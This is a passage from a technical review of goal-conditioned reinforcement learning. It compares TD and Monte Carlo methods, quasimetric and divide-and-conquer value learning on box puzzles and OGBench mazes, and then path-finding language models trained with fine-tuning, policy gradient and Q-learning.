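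Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared three methods. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network. C-learning, used here in its Monte Carlo form, trains its critic by yes-or-no classification. Contrastive RL is the Monte Carlo method that took the long path in the 95/5 gridworld. Each agent collected 500 million steps of its own experience in episodes of up to 100 steps, and trained for 5 million updates (the paper's table of settings gives 1 million). The results are mostly averages over five random seeds, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

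With one box, DQN was nearly perfect on both the training and test tasks. Contrastive RL and C-learning did far worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN had any real success on the test, until its success rate fell to 0% at four boxes.

The reason for DQN's failure seems to be that the agent wandered into unfamiliar states. It should move all the boxes to a neighbouring quarter first and then on to the target. If it moves one box diagonally too early, it creates an arrangement that training never included, and its values there are guesses. Counting the arrangements shows how much easier this mistake becomes:

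| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Share with all boxes inside two neighbouring quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

The last column gives the number of arrangements needed for the training tasks. With one box, this includes every possible arrangement, so the agent can't end up in one that the tasks don't need. Only a fifth of the arrangements are needed with four boxes.

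DQN's failure is therefore weak evidence for the argument about trajectories that never meet. The program stored up to 10 million recent steps, several times the number of possible states even with four boxes, so trajectories probably still met quite often. The failure does show that TD learning can fail even when its data contains the pieces of a solution, because one wrong move takes the agent away from the states where its value estimates are reliable.

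Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest training online agents to stay near familiar observations, much as behaviour regularisation keeps offline policies near recorded actions. With a skewed dataset, this rule would also raise the question of how to treat rarely seen states, since the states on a rare short route appear in the data, but seldom.

### When one box is already in place

The second puzzle, Few-to-Many, is a closed test of generalised stitching. In training, some boxes already sit on their targets and the agent places the others. At test time, none of the boxes start on their targets. The starting and final arrangements are each familiar, but no training task involves moving all the boxes.

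On a 5 by 5 grid with four boxes, contrastive RL still did well on the test when it had only needed to move three boxes in training. For all three methods, the gap between training and test success widened as more boxes started on target. DQN, which was trained with TD, did best in the harder settings.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues then tested TD and Monte Carlo versions of both DQN and C-learning on a puzzle with three boxes, one of which was already in place during training. DQN trained with TD had almost no generalisation gap. Contrastive RL and both versions of C-learning also generalised well, and only the Monte Carlo version of DQN did badly.

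They think poor exploration limited that version's performance. Its training goals may also have contributed. Half of the goals for DQN were random states, and when a trajectory didn't reach one, the Monte Carlo target was zero even if the goal was reachable. The TD form can correct this because its target includes the estimated value of the next state.

This puzzle may be easier for Monte Carlo methods than Quarters because a critic that has learned roughly how many steps each misplaced box adds could extend the pattern from two boxes to three. Alternatively, some training episodes may have moved all three boxes by accident, since the agents chose their moves with a lot of randomness. Hindsight relabelling would turn such an episode into a complete example of the test task, which would be the same kind of leak that Ghugare and colleagues found in the D4RL mazes. In Quarters, though, any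 such episodes were not enough for the Monte Carlo methods to succeed.

The choice of distance inside the critic might also be expected to help with joining. A *quasimetric* is a measure of distance that always satisfies

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g),$$

but allows the way back to be longer than the way there. If the network knows the distances of two legs, the inequality limits its estimate for the whole journey, even if nobody has made it. Bortkiewicz and colleagues gave contrastive RL a quasimetric in place of its usual straight-line distance, in puzzles with three boxes. Its success rate fell and it learned more slowly. They attribute this to symmetry, since every route in the puzzle takes as many steps in reverse. Straight-line distance satisfies the same inequality, so the experiment mainly tests whether allowing for asymmetry helps, and quasimetric methods have done better on some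 offline benchmarks.

### How much a larger network helps

The ordinary critic in these experiments had two hidden layers of 256 units. Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced it with one that had eight layers of 1,024 units, with over a hundred times as many connections between hidden layers. In Few-to-Many, this raised test success and narrowed the generalisation gap for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. Contrastive RL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD-trained C-learning improved the most. The larger network also had a different design, including connections that skip layers, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

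The original abstract described the gap between TD and Monte Carlo methods as significantly smaller than the gap between small and large networks. The revised abstract, published at ICML 2026, claims only that larger networks narrow the gap between TD and Monte Carlo methods. The experiments support this more cautious claim better, since the Quarters results show a clear advantage for TD learning.

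A larger network can help an online agent learn more from its data and collect better data. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by having one contrastive RL agent collect data while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that data. When the collector had a deep network and explored well, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. Both learners did about equally badly when the collector had a shallow network and explored poorly, so the larger network did not make up for poor coverage.

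Wang and colleagues also tested stitching directly, with a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. In training, every start was within 3 units of its goal, but the test goals were up to 6 units away. They used contrastive RL, which does not bootstrap. A network with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, one with 16 had moderate success, and one with 64 sometimes reached the farthest. The TD methods they tried did no better with more than 4 layers, whereas in the box puzzle a larger critic helped both kinds of method.

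A plot of the learned values in a related maze suggests that the extra layers helped the critic account for walls. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the corridor. Joining by similarity works only if the network can tell which places are really close, and in a maze it has to learn this.

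If so, a better measure of distance might replace many layers. In *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) changed contrastive RL to measure distance in *hyperbolic space*, a curved space that resembles a branching tree at large scales. They first checked that this suits a maze, using pairs of goals that were about equally far from the robot in a straight line but had routes of very different lengths. The hyperbolic critic was better than an ordinary one at telling which route was longer.

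In the stitching test Wang and colleagues used, a 16-layer hyperbolic agent beat the average of 64-layer ordinary agents. In a harder maze with a simulated humanoid, a 64-layer hyperbolic agent stayed at the goal for about 240 steps, compared with about 100 for a 1,024-layer ordinary agent. The improvement from hyperbolic space depends on the maze's walls. In an open arena, where the straight line is the right route, the curved space made performance worse unless Klein and colleagues flattened it almost completely. These results suggest that larger networks did better in the earlier experiments partly because they made up for an unsuitable measure of distance.

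### From online puzzles to fixed data

All the agents in the box puzzle gathered their own data, and larger networks seem to help much less reliably when the data are fixed. In preliminary tests on the offline OGBench tasks, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that deeper networks helped contrastive RL, and 4 layers often gave the highest success rate. Klein and colleagues looked at the same results in more detail and note that depth helped on the one stitching task and hurt on both ordinary navigation tasks. Their hyperbolic critic improved results on all three. Extra layers also did not help Ghugare and colleagues' decision transformer. They attributed the little stitching it did to spurious relations in the data, which are also called shortcuts but are different from short routes.

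Bootstrapping doesn't guarantee success on fixed data either. On OGBench datasets made of short fragments, *MSPR* (2026) reports average success rates of 30% for contrastive RL, 32% for goal-conditioned cloning, and 32% and 44% for two TD methods related to implicit Q-learning. A method that also chose intermediate goals reached 87%, a much larger difference than the one between TD and Monte Carlo values.

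TD learning may still help in other ways. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) trained models to generate new goals for a cloned policy. Models trained with TD objectives could generate goals beyond the end of any one recorded trajectory, and training on these goals improved the policy on a variety of offline stitching tasks. The policy itself was still trained with supervised learning, and TD learning was used only to add to its training data.

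Online collection also matters for a reason unrelated to network size. In the box puzzle, the stored experience came to at most 2% of everything the agent collected, so as the agent improved, a Monte Carlo critic was evaluating a better and better policy. This amounts to many rounds of policy improvement. In the two-fork example, one extra round was enough to reveal the short route, but a Monte Carlo learner with a fixed log gets only the first round. Good online results for Monte Carlo methods therefore don't imply that they would find a rare short route offline.

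The puzzle also gives the agent little reason to be quick. An attempt counts as a success if all the boxes are on target within the time limit, so an agent that always took a long route could score as well as one that took the shortest. Even at test time, the agents' moves were about as random as a uniform choice among three of the six available actions. Testing the preference for rare short routes would require training both kinds of method on a fixed dataset in which most trajectories solve the puzzle slowly and a few solve it quickly, then counting the moves each trained agent makes.

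Generalisation between similar states would let a network join the bakery to the florist, but it could also make a rare route harder to find, because a network that treats neighbouring states or actions as alike also blends their values. At M in the two-fork example, the hop is worth 1 and the average recorded trip is worth 0.418. If the network pulls its estimate for the hop towards that average, Q-learning still chooses B at the start as long as the estimate stays above 0.656, which allows a pull of up to 59% of the way. With a stronger pull, the policy takes A and misses the short route.

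## Long mazes, where errors in learned values build up

Episodes in the box puzzle lasted at most 100 steps, but a simulated humanoid needs up to 3,000 steps to reach its goal in the largest OGBench maze. Ordinary TD learning almost stops working at that distance. In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues report that with a billion recorded steps to learn from, one-step TD learning reached the goal in 3% of attempts and Monte Carlo regression in 79%. Monte Carlo regression did far better even though it only learns how long the recorded trips took, while TD learning is supposed to find shorter ones.

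### One error per step

A TD learner estimates the distance to a goal as one step plus its own estimate from the next state. If fitting the estimate at $s_t$ adds an error $e_t$, then over a route of $T$ steps

$$\hat d(s_0) = 1 + \hat d(s_1) + e_0 = \dots = T + e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{T-1}.$$

Independent errors partly cancel, so if each estimate is randomly one step too long or too short, the total error over 1,000 steps is typically about 32 steps. A consistent bias of a tenth of a step adds up to 100 steps over the same route.

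Choosing the best next action creates a consistent bias, because the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too optimistic. If two actions are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be one step too long or one step too short, the shorter estimate is half a step too short on average. If this happens at every step, a goal 1,000 steps away appears only 500 steps away.

Over long distances, discounting makes the differences in value between neighboring positions so small that even minor errors in learned values can hide them. With a discount of 0.999, a goal 3,000 steps away is worth 0.050, and moving one step closer adds only 0.00005.

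Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested the effect of distance with a simulated combination lock, a row of states where the correct action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained two Q-learning networks, one with targets that look one recorded step ahead and the other with targets that look 64 steps ahead. Both networks had the same correct values to learn, but the 64-step version needs only 1/64 as many successive updates to carry a value from the goal to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster, and its values had large errors.

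More data and larger networks did not solve the problem on robot tasks. The same study trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount, and none could solve all four tasks. Networks with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but still fell well short. Missing data is an unlikely explanation, because the same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects when trained on data from the same scripts.

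### What longer targets cost

A target based on the value $n$ recorded steps ahead has the form $\gamma^n Q(s_{i+n}, a_{i+n}, g)$. With $n = 100$, a value needs only about 30 updates to propagate across 3,000 steps. But the target discounts for all $n$ steps, even if the driver took a detour and fewer steps would have been enough.

In the two-fork example, Q-learning finds the rare short route with one-step targets. With two-step targets, the target for B includes the recorded choice at M, so B falls back to its Monte Carlo value and the learner takes A.

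Monte Carlo regression trains on the full recorded time to the goal. These targets are observations, so no error passes from one state's estimate to the next. But they can vary a lot from trip to trip, and they include every detour. If a driver goes from the estate to the bakery and then to a school next door to the estate, the trip makes the school look far from the estate.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports how the success rate of $n$-step TD learning changes with $n$. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over ten random seeds.

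| Task | $n=1$ | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in the giant maze | 0 | 0 | 6 | 46 | 72 | 75 |
| Robot arm moving three cubes | 52 | 71 | 67 | 50 | 46 | 31 |

Longer targets make TD learning work in the maze but hurt it on the cubes, probably because a script collected the cube data by moving random blocks to random places. A long stretch of that data usually includes moves that don't help with the goal. In the giant maze, 100 steps are a small part of one walk, and the robot usually heads in one direction during them.

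### Joining two halves of a route

*Transitive RL* uses a different way to shorten the chain of updates. As with the quasimetric in the box puzzle, the shortest distance $d^*$ can't exceed the distance through any other place $w$:

$$d^*(s,g) \le d^*(s,w) + d^*(w,g).$$

This is the triangle inequality. In a world without chance, the optimal value is $V^* = \gamma^{d^*}$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, a longer distance means a smaller value, so the inequality turns round and the sum becomes a product:

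$$V^*(s,g) \ge V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g).$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ lies on a shortest route. A learner can therefore find the correct value by trying every possible $w$ and keeping the best:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g),$$

with $V = 1$ if the agent is already at the goal and $V = \gamma$ if the goal is one step away. This is the idea behind the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network.

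Suppose a goal is 1,024 steps away and the learner starts with only the values of single steps. The first round joins pairs of single steps to get values for places 2 steps apart. The second round joins those into 4 steps, and the third into 8. Since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, the tenth round reaches the goal. One-step TD learning extends its reach by one step per round, so it needs 1,023 rounds.

Having fewer rounds does not mean making fewer errors in total. Joining 1,024 single steps takes $512 + 256 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}023$ joins in any order. If each join makes the estimated distance wrong by $b$, the error for a route of length $T$ is

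$$e(T) = 2\,e(T/2) + b = (T-1)\,b,$$

the same as for TD learning. Jeon and Lee derive this more generally and conclude that worst-case bounds can't separate the two approaches.

The advantage is that information passes through fewer stages. A long-range value is unreliable until all the values it depends on have settled. In the *Transitive RL* experiments, the targets came from a copy of the network that moved 0.5% of the way towards the current one at each training step, which is a lag of roughly 200 steps. A chain of 1,023 such lags would take about 200,000 of the million training steps, while a chain of ten would take about 2,000. These are rough estimates, because a network can also generalise from one distance to another.

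### How Transitive RL limits overestimation

The max over $w$ is dangerous for the same reason as the max over actions. A large dataset contains millions of places to try, and a single one with an inflated value is enough to make a distant goal look close. Park and colleagues therefore consider only places that the same recorded trip passed between $s$ and $g$. They also replace the max with the expectile method from implicit Q-learning, which gives extra weight to targets above the current estimate. For three moments $i \le k < j$ on one trip, the program trains $Q(s_i,a_i,s_j)$ towards

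$$Q(s_i,a_i,s_k)\,Q(s_k,a_k,s_j).$$

It uses the exact value when either part is a single step, and it can give short stretches more weight because the long ones depend on them. The midpoint $k$ is random, so the two parts are seldom equal. But the longer part averages at most three-quarters of the whole, and Park and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds is at most $\log T/\log(4/3)$, or about 24 for 1,024 steps.

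Drawing $w$ from anywhere in the dataset instead reduced performance substantially. A random place is rarely on the way to the goal, so the learner would need a much stronger preference for high targets to find the few useful places.

However, the safeguard gives up part of the original rule's advantage. In the two-fork example, the max over all places and actions would combine B with the hop and find the short route. The practical version uses the recorded action at M, which is the detour in 38 of the 40 trips. With an expectile of 0.7, the higher of two settings in the paper's comparison, and each trip counted once, B has a value of 0.41 and A has a value of 0.59, so the policy takes A. It would switch to B only at an expectile of about 0.94, just as implicit Q-learning did.

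The update can't stitch either, because it never pairs a state with a goal from another trip.

An expectile above 0.5 was crucial in the giant humanoid maze, but perhaps not because it helped the method avoid detours. Monte Carlo regression, which weights high and low targets equally, also scored 79% there. The higher expectile puts extra weight on high targets, which may mainly have corrected values that came out too low from multiplying two estimates.

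### Distances that obey the triangle inequality by design

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, build the triangle inequality into the network. Their method, *temporal metric distillation* (TMD), represents each place as a list of numbers. The distance from $x$ to $y$ depends on how far the numbers for $x$ exceed those for $y$:

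$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\;\max(0,\;x_i-y_i).$$

Since $x_i - z_i = (x_i-y_i)+(y_i-z_i)$, the distance from $x$ to $z$ cannot exceed the distance through $y$, whatever numbers the network produces. The formula is therefore a quasimetric. Because this limit holds for every $y$, the learner doesn't have to search for a good midpoint.

TMD first learns distances from the recorded behaviour by contrastive learning, as the Monte Carlo method in the 95/5 gridworld did. That alone would let it join trips but not improve on the drivers' choices. The improvement comes from treating a state with a chosen action, written $(s,a)$, as a place of its own. Under the recorded behaviour, the distance from a state to one of its actions is

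$$d^\beta\big(s,(s,a)\big) = -\log\beta(a\mid s),$$

so a rare action is literally far away. In the two-fork example, the hop makes up 5% of the choices at M, which puts it at a distance of 3.0. One step has length $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$, so the hop's rarity counts as 28 extra steps.

TMD adds a rule that this distance must be zero, because an agent can choose any action at no cost. The triangle inequality then gives

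$$d(s,g) \;\le\; 0 + d\big((s,a),g\big)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The hop reduces the distance from M to the goal to one step, and B becomes the better choice at S. The rule serves the same purpose as the max in Q-learning.

A third condition links each action to what happens next:

$$d\big((s,a),g\big) = -\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big] - \log\gamma.$$

Averaging over next states $s'$ keeps the learner from treating an action with random outcomes as if it always turned out well. Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the three conditions leads to the optimal distances, even with random transitions, if the dataset covers every state and action.

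In practice, only the triangle inequality holds exactly. Penalties encourage the other two conditions, alongside a contrastive loss that still reflects the recorded frequencies. Myers and colleagues weight the penalties against this loss for each environment, according to how much stitching and randomness they expect, so the learned distance for a rare action might remain too large. The zero-distance penalty also applies to actions taken elsewhere in the data. If the network wrongly predicted that the unexplored alley led quickly to the office, the triangle inequality would spread that error, much as the max does in Q-learning.

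### Learning short stretches before long ones

Jeon and Lee return to joining halves but control the order of training. Their method, *divide-and-conquer RL* (DCRL), repeatedly halves a stretch of a recorded trip until only single steps remain. A stretch of 1,024 steps produces a tree of 2,047 nested segments. The program trains on the single steps first, then the pairs, and so on up to the full stretch. It works through 128 trees at once so that each batch mixes segments of different lengths.

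Each target is the product of the values of the two halves, with no max and no extra weight on high targets. This avoids the bias from choosing among noisy estimates, but it only learns how long the recorded route took. Let $e(s,g)$ be the number of unnecessary steps on that route. Jeon and Lee show that

$$e(s,g) \ge e(s,w) + e(w,g).$$

The trip from the estate to the bakery and on to the school shows why, because it can be a long detour even when both halves are as short as possible.

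DCRL therefore trains the same network with a second loss, a form of TD learning that can join different trips. This loss uses $n$-step targets, goals from the whole dataset and an expectile of 0.7, and the tree gives it better long-range values to start from. Across ten standard OGBench environments, DCRL averaged 68% success. Without the second loss it averaged 45%, even with a higher expectile in the tree, and without the tree it averaged 39%. Choosing the best of ten possible split points, instead of always using the midpoint, reduced the average to 62%.

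Jeon and Lee measured the errors directly by adapting the combination lock so that any state could be a goal. They looked at pairs of states at least half the lock's length apart. With 2,048 states, 64-step TD learning misjudged the distance by an average of 9.1 steps. DCRL's error was 1.8 steps with 1,024 states and changed little as the lock grew. When the program trained on the same kinds of segments in random order, the error at 2,048 states rose to 9.1 steps.

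Training order also mattered in the giant humanoid maze, where training the long stretches first cut success from 93% to 18%. Splitting at random points instead of midpoints made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that unfinished short-range values were harming the long-range ones. The lock doesn't test whether DCRL overcomes bad examples, though, because the recorded way forward is also the shortest.

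### Scores on data that do and don't require stitching

OGBench has several kinds of maze data. In the "navigate" datasets, a robot walks to one random goal after another. The "stitch" datasets contain only trips of at most four maze cells, so a policy may have to combine up to eight of them. In the "explore" datasets, the robot changes direction at random every ten steps. Each task has five fixed pairs of starts and goals, and the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

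The next table compares scores on the same maze with different data to show how much stitching matters. The TMD scores come from Myers and colleagues, and the rest come from the OGBench paper by Park and colleagues. Quasimetric RL is an older method that also builds in the triangle inequality but assumes that nothing is random. HIQL has one policy that chooses an intermediate goal and another that walks to it.

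| Robot, maze and data | Cloning | Contrastive RL (Monte Carlo) | Implicit Q-learning (TD) | Quasimetric RL | TMD | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large, navigate | 29 | 39 | 34 | 86 | – | 58 |
| Point, large, stitch | 7 | 0 | 31 | 84 | – | 13 |
| Ant, large, navigate | 24 | 83 | 34 | 75 | 82 | 91 |
| Ant, large, stitch | 3 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 37 | 67 |
| Humanoid, medium, navigate | 8 | 60 | 27 | 21 | 65 | 89 |
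| Humanoid, medium, stitch | 29 | 36 | 12 | 18 | 69 | 88 |

The results for the moving point match the usual account of stitching. Contrastive RL drops from 39% to 0% when the data contain only short trips, while implicit Q-learning hardly changes. With the ant and the humanoid, however, implicit Q-learning scores below contrastive RL on both kinds of data. These robots take more steps to cover the same distance and are much harder to control, so the ability to stitch may not help if the learned values are too inaccurate to use.

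TMD's advantage over contrastive RL is much larger on the stitch data, as its design would suggest. On the ant's stitch data, contrastive RL scored 11% and TMD scored 37%, while an earlier method with a quasimetric distance but without TMD's two extra penalties scored 29%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the triangle inequality, although the earlier method's network also differed in other ways. But in the box puzzle, a quasimetric distance made results worse.

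The results were less clear in a maze with random teleporters. With stitch data, TMD moved the point to its goal 29% of the time, compared with 4% for contrastive RL and 9% for quasimetric RL. But cloning succeeded 32% of the time, and a simpler relative of implicit Q-learning succeeded 44% of the time.

Myers and colleagues do not compare TMD with HIQL, which did better on all four ant and humanoid datasets in the table. HIQL learns its values in the same way as that simpler relative of implicit Q-learning, which scored 12% on the humanoid's stitch data, compared with HIQL's 88%. The two methods differ in how the policy uses the values. One nearby intermediate goal can be much better than another, even when single actions have almost the same long-range value. This suggests that accumulated errors do the most damage when a policy has to choose each small movement by how much it helps reach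 a distant goal.

The largest tests of Transitive RL and DCRL used navigate data in the giant maze and "play" data for the robot arm, in which a script presses random buttons or moves random cubes. The datasets contained a billion steps, except the four-cube dataset, which contained 100 million. The table gives the success rates that Jeon and Lee report. SHARSA, a method from the horizon study, uses intermediate goals, as HIQL does.

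| Task | Cloning | One-step TD | $n$-step TD | Monte Carlo regression | Transitive RL | DCRL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 93 | 42 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 0 | 19 | 92 | 47 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 0 | 13 | 53 | 37 | 51 | 87 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 74 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

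Transitive RL does no better than Monte Carlo regression in the maze, where the data include long walks and a policy has less need to stitch. It does better in the puzzles, where pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The recorded presses are random, so the time between two patterns is a poor guide to the fewest presses needed. The four-cube task requires the policy to combine moves in orders that the data may not contain. Transitive RL scored 0 there, as one might expect from a method that never joins trips. DCRL scored 37% and ordinary implicit Q-learning, an older TD method, scored 41%, so the tree gave no advantage over it on this task.

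The new methods also lose their lead in smaller mazes with the usual amount of data. On the ant's large maze with navigate data, Transitive RL scored 46% and DCRL 60%, compared with 85% for contrastive RL. Contrastive RL also beat both in the medium and large humanoid mazes.

Comparisons across papers are risky. TMD scored 65% on the medium humanoid maze in its own paper but 9% in Jeon and Lee's tests, which specified the goal only by its position. Transitive RL scored 79% in the giant maze in the main comparison, but the versions of it in Jeon and Lee's separate comparison of training strategies scored at most 54%. DCRL scored higher than both, but the size of its lead depends on which figure is right.

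### What a success rate leaves out

OGBench defines the task as reaching a goal in the fewest steps, but its main score measures only whether the robot gets there. An attempt in the giant humanoid maze can last 4,000 steps, while the shortest route between the most distant start and goal pair takes about 3,000. A robot can therefore waste a quarter of its time on that pair and still get a full score, and it can waste much more on closer pairs.

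The datasets don't control how rare the short routes are either. The scripts choose goals, directions, buttons and cubes at random, so the share of trips that take a good route depends on the layout. A high score shows that a method can cover long distances with mixed data, but not that it would choose a route taken by 5% of drivers over one taken by 95%.

OGBench includes tools for changing its datasets, so researchers could repeat the 95/5 test in a large maze with different shares of short trips and count the steps each policy takes. They could also move the fork between the two routes further from the goal, while keeping the share of short trips and the number of steps saved the same, to measure how much of any failure came from distance and how much from rarity.

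## Language models that learn to find paths in graphs

A language model, which repeatedly predicts the next word or symbol, can plan a route across town by listing the places on the way. The text so far is the state and the next place name is the action, so training on recorded routes is a form of behavioural cloning. Unlike a driver, the model can name a place that no road connects to the last one. The experiments below mostly use small models trained on artificial graphs, so they are better evidence about training objectives than about what large language models can do.

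### Fine-tuning copies the counts

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on routes of this kind in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. Their main graph had 100 nodes and a link probability of 0.15. Each training text gave the start and the target, then a path between them. They used about 20% of the connected pairs for training, with ten random-walk paths for each, and kept the other pairs for testing. The model was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the standard network for language models.

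*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to predict each next node in the recorded paths. Wang and colleagues assume that the prediction depends only on the target $g$ and the current node $s$, which fits the attention patterns they measured. They prove that the best fit to the data is then

$$\pi(k\mid s,g)=\frac{N(g,s,k)}{\sum_{k'}N(g,s,k')},$$

where $N(g,s,k)$ counts how often recorded paths to $g$ went from $s$ to $k$. A tabular behavioural clone learns the same ratio, without the target as an input. On the two-fork dataset, a perfectly fine-tuned model would take the short route 2% of the time.

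If the log has no examples for a given pair of target and current node, the theorem allows any prediction. In practice, a transformer can still predict correctly for some of these pairs. The simplified version that Wang and colleagues analyse adds two scores for each candidate node, one for following the current node and one for leading to the target. It can learn the first score from paths to any target, so it doesn't need examples of every pair.

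But this doesn't let the model stitch recorded paths together. In the bakery example, no recorded path to the office includes any place before the bakery, so the data gives no evidence that those places lead to the office. Fine-tuning therefore has trouble with missing coverage as well as skewed frequencies.

Wang and colleagues showed the effect of frequency with Blocksworld, a planning test in which the model rearranges blocks one move at a time. The graph's nodes are the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks. The 50,000 training paths included every possible move at least once, but fine-tuning gave low weights to some of the rare ones. Both kinds of reinforcement learning captured the moves better, and Q-learning recovered nearly all of them.

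### What policy gradient adds

*Policy gradient* methods have the model write its own paths and raise the probability of those that earn a reward. For a path $\tau$ with reward $R(\tau)$, the basic version minimises

$$-R(\tau)\sum_t \log\pi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,g).$$

If a correct path earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, incorrect paths add nothing to the policy gradient loss, which then equals the fine-tuning loss on the model's own correct paths. Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem and conclude that policy gradient does better than fine-tuning mainly because exploration keeps adding new correct paths to the training data.

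Their experiment fits this explanation. When they continued training from the same fine-tuned model, more fine-tuning on the old paths steadily reduced test accuracy, while every version of policy gradient improved it. They also prove in a second theorem that, for the pairs used in training, the probability of writing a wrong path goes to zero.

An offline learner doesn't get this benefit. All 100 trips in the two-fork dataset reach the goal, so they would all get a reward of 1, and training on the log with this loss would clone it again.

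Exploration alone would not create a preference for the short route either, because a valid path of 11 steps gets the same reward as one of 2 steps. With a discounted reward, policy gradient would at first make B less likely, as repeated relabelling did in the two-fork example.

### Why the answers become alike

Policy gradient keeps changing the model even after the model reaches perfect accuracy on its training pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the model's choices then become less evenly spread across the valid next nodes.

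Suppose two next nodes are both valid, and the model picks the first with probability $q$. With a step size of $c$, picking the first node widens the gap between their scores by $2c(1-q)$ in its favour, and picking the second moves the gap back by $2cq$. The average change is

$$q\cdot 2c(1-q)-(1-q)\cdot 2cq=0.$$

The gap therefore drifts at random, with no pull back towards the middle. If $q$ starts at 0.5 and $c$ is 0.5, one update moves $q$ to either 0.62 or 0.38. The drift slows as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, because the model then picks the same node almost every time. As a result, $q$ tends to stay near the extremes.

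This drift doesn't depend on which route is shorter. With small steps, the symmetry of the process also means that a node that starts out less likely has less than an even chance of being the more likely one at any given later time. So a rare short route will usually end up less likely than a common long one.

Wang and colleagues measured diversity by sampling 100 answers for each pair and counting the different correct paths. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, policy gradient reached and kept 100% training accuracy, but eventually produced only one path per pair. Test accuracy also fell as training continued.

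The theorem depends on the reward scheme. If a correct path earned 0 and an incorrect one −1, the updates would stop once every path was correct, which would also end the drift.

A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model preserves some diversity. Wang and colleagues show that any next node that keeps a positive probability then satisfies

$$\pi(k\mid s,g)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(k\mid s,g)\,e^{p(k)/\alpha},$$

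where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the fine-tuned model, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $p(k)$ is the chance that a path through $k$ turns out correct. This is the formula for a policy held near the data, with correctness in place of value. If all the valid next nodes are equally likely to lead to a correct path, their relative frequencies stay as they were in the fine-tuned model.

The penalty also limits accuracy because it makes it hard to raise the probability of a valid node that was unlikely under the original model. When Wang and colleagues trained on pairs that were missing from the fine-tuned model's training data, accuracy on those pairs was much higher with a weak penalty or none. With no penalty, however, the model lost some of what it had learned. A penalty strength of 0.0001 was the best compromise.

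Supervised learning can also reduce diversity. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on small board games improved accuracy but often concentrated a model's choices more than was needed for that accuracy. Training on several optimal moves for each position partly prevented this. The count formula preserves only the variety in the data, and a dataset with one recommended move per position has none. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one remedy for reinforcement learning, which rewards final answers that the model has rarely produced. This requires new samples, which an offline learner can't collect.

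### Q-learning needs to know which moves are legal

Wang and colleagues also trained the model with Q-learning, treating its score for each next node as an action value. When they rewarded it only for completing a correct path, its accuracy was near zero on both training and test pairs.

This happens because Q-learning values a move by the reward it expects from the next node onward. When the only reward comes at the end, going to the bakery has the same value whether or not a road leads there. The model can write any name at any point, so every node also appears equally good to continue from. Wang and colleagues prove that, for each target, the scores of all next nodes other than the target become equal.

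They fixed this with a *process reward*, which gives 1 for reaching the target and −1 for each move along a link that doesn't exist. The values for next nodes other than the target then converge to:

| | Next node can reach the target | Next node cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Link exists | 1 | 0 |
| No such link | 0 | −1 |

Q-learning learns the same value for every valid next node, however often the node appeared in training, so it doesn't push the model to drop any of them. In the experiments, it matched policy gradient's training accuracy, had much higher test accuracy and kept a wider range of correct paths.

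This version of Q-learning has no discount, so it values short and long routes equally. On the two-fork dataset, a policy that broke ties at random would take B half the time and the hop half the time, following the short route on 25% of trips. The clone follows it on 2%, and the difference arises only because Q-learning ignores how often each move appears in the data. In Blocksworld, where moves can be undone, even a step away from the target has a value of 1 if the target is still reachable.

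The proof also assumes that training keeps trying every combination of target, current node and next node, including illegal moves. An earlier version of the model can generate the paths. Q-learning worked about as well when they came from the original fine-tuned model, which is useful because large training systems often learn from slightly outdated samples.

However, this was still new experience with rewards. A fixed log of valid paths contains no illegal moves, so the learner would never receive the −1 reward and would have to estimate the values of missing links without data. Offline Q-learning has the same problem with the unexplored alley.

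### Star graphs and a misleading cue

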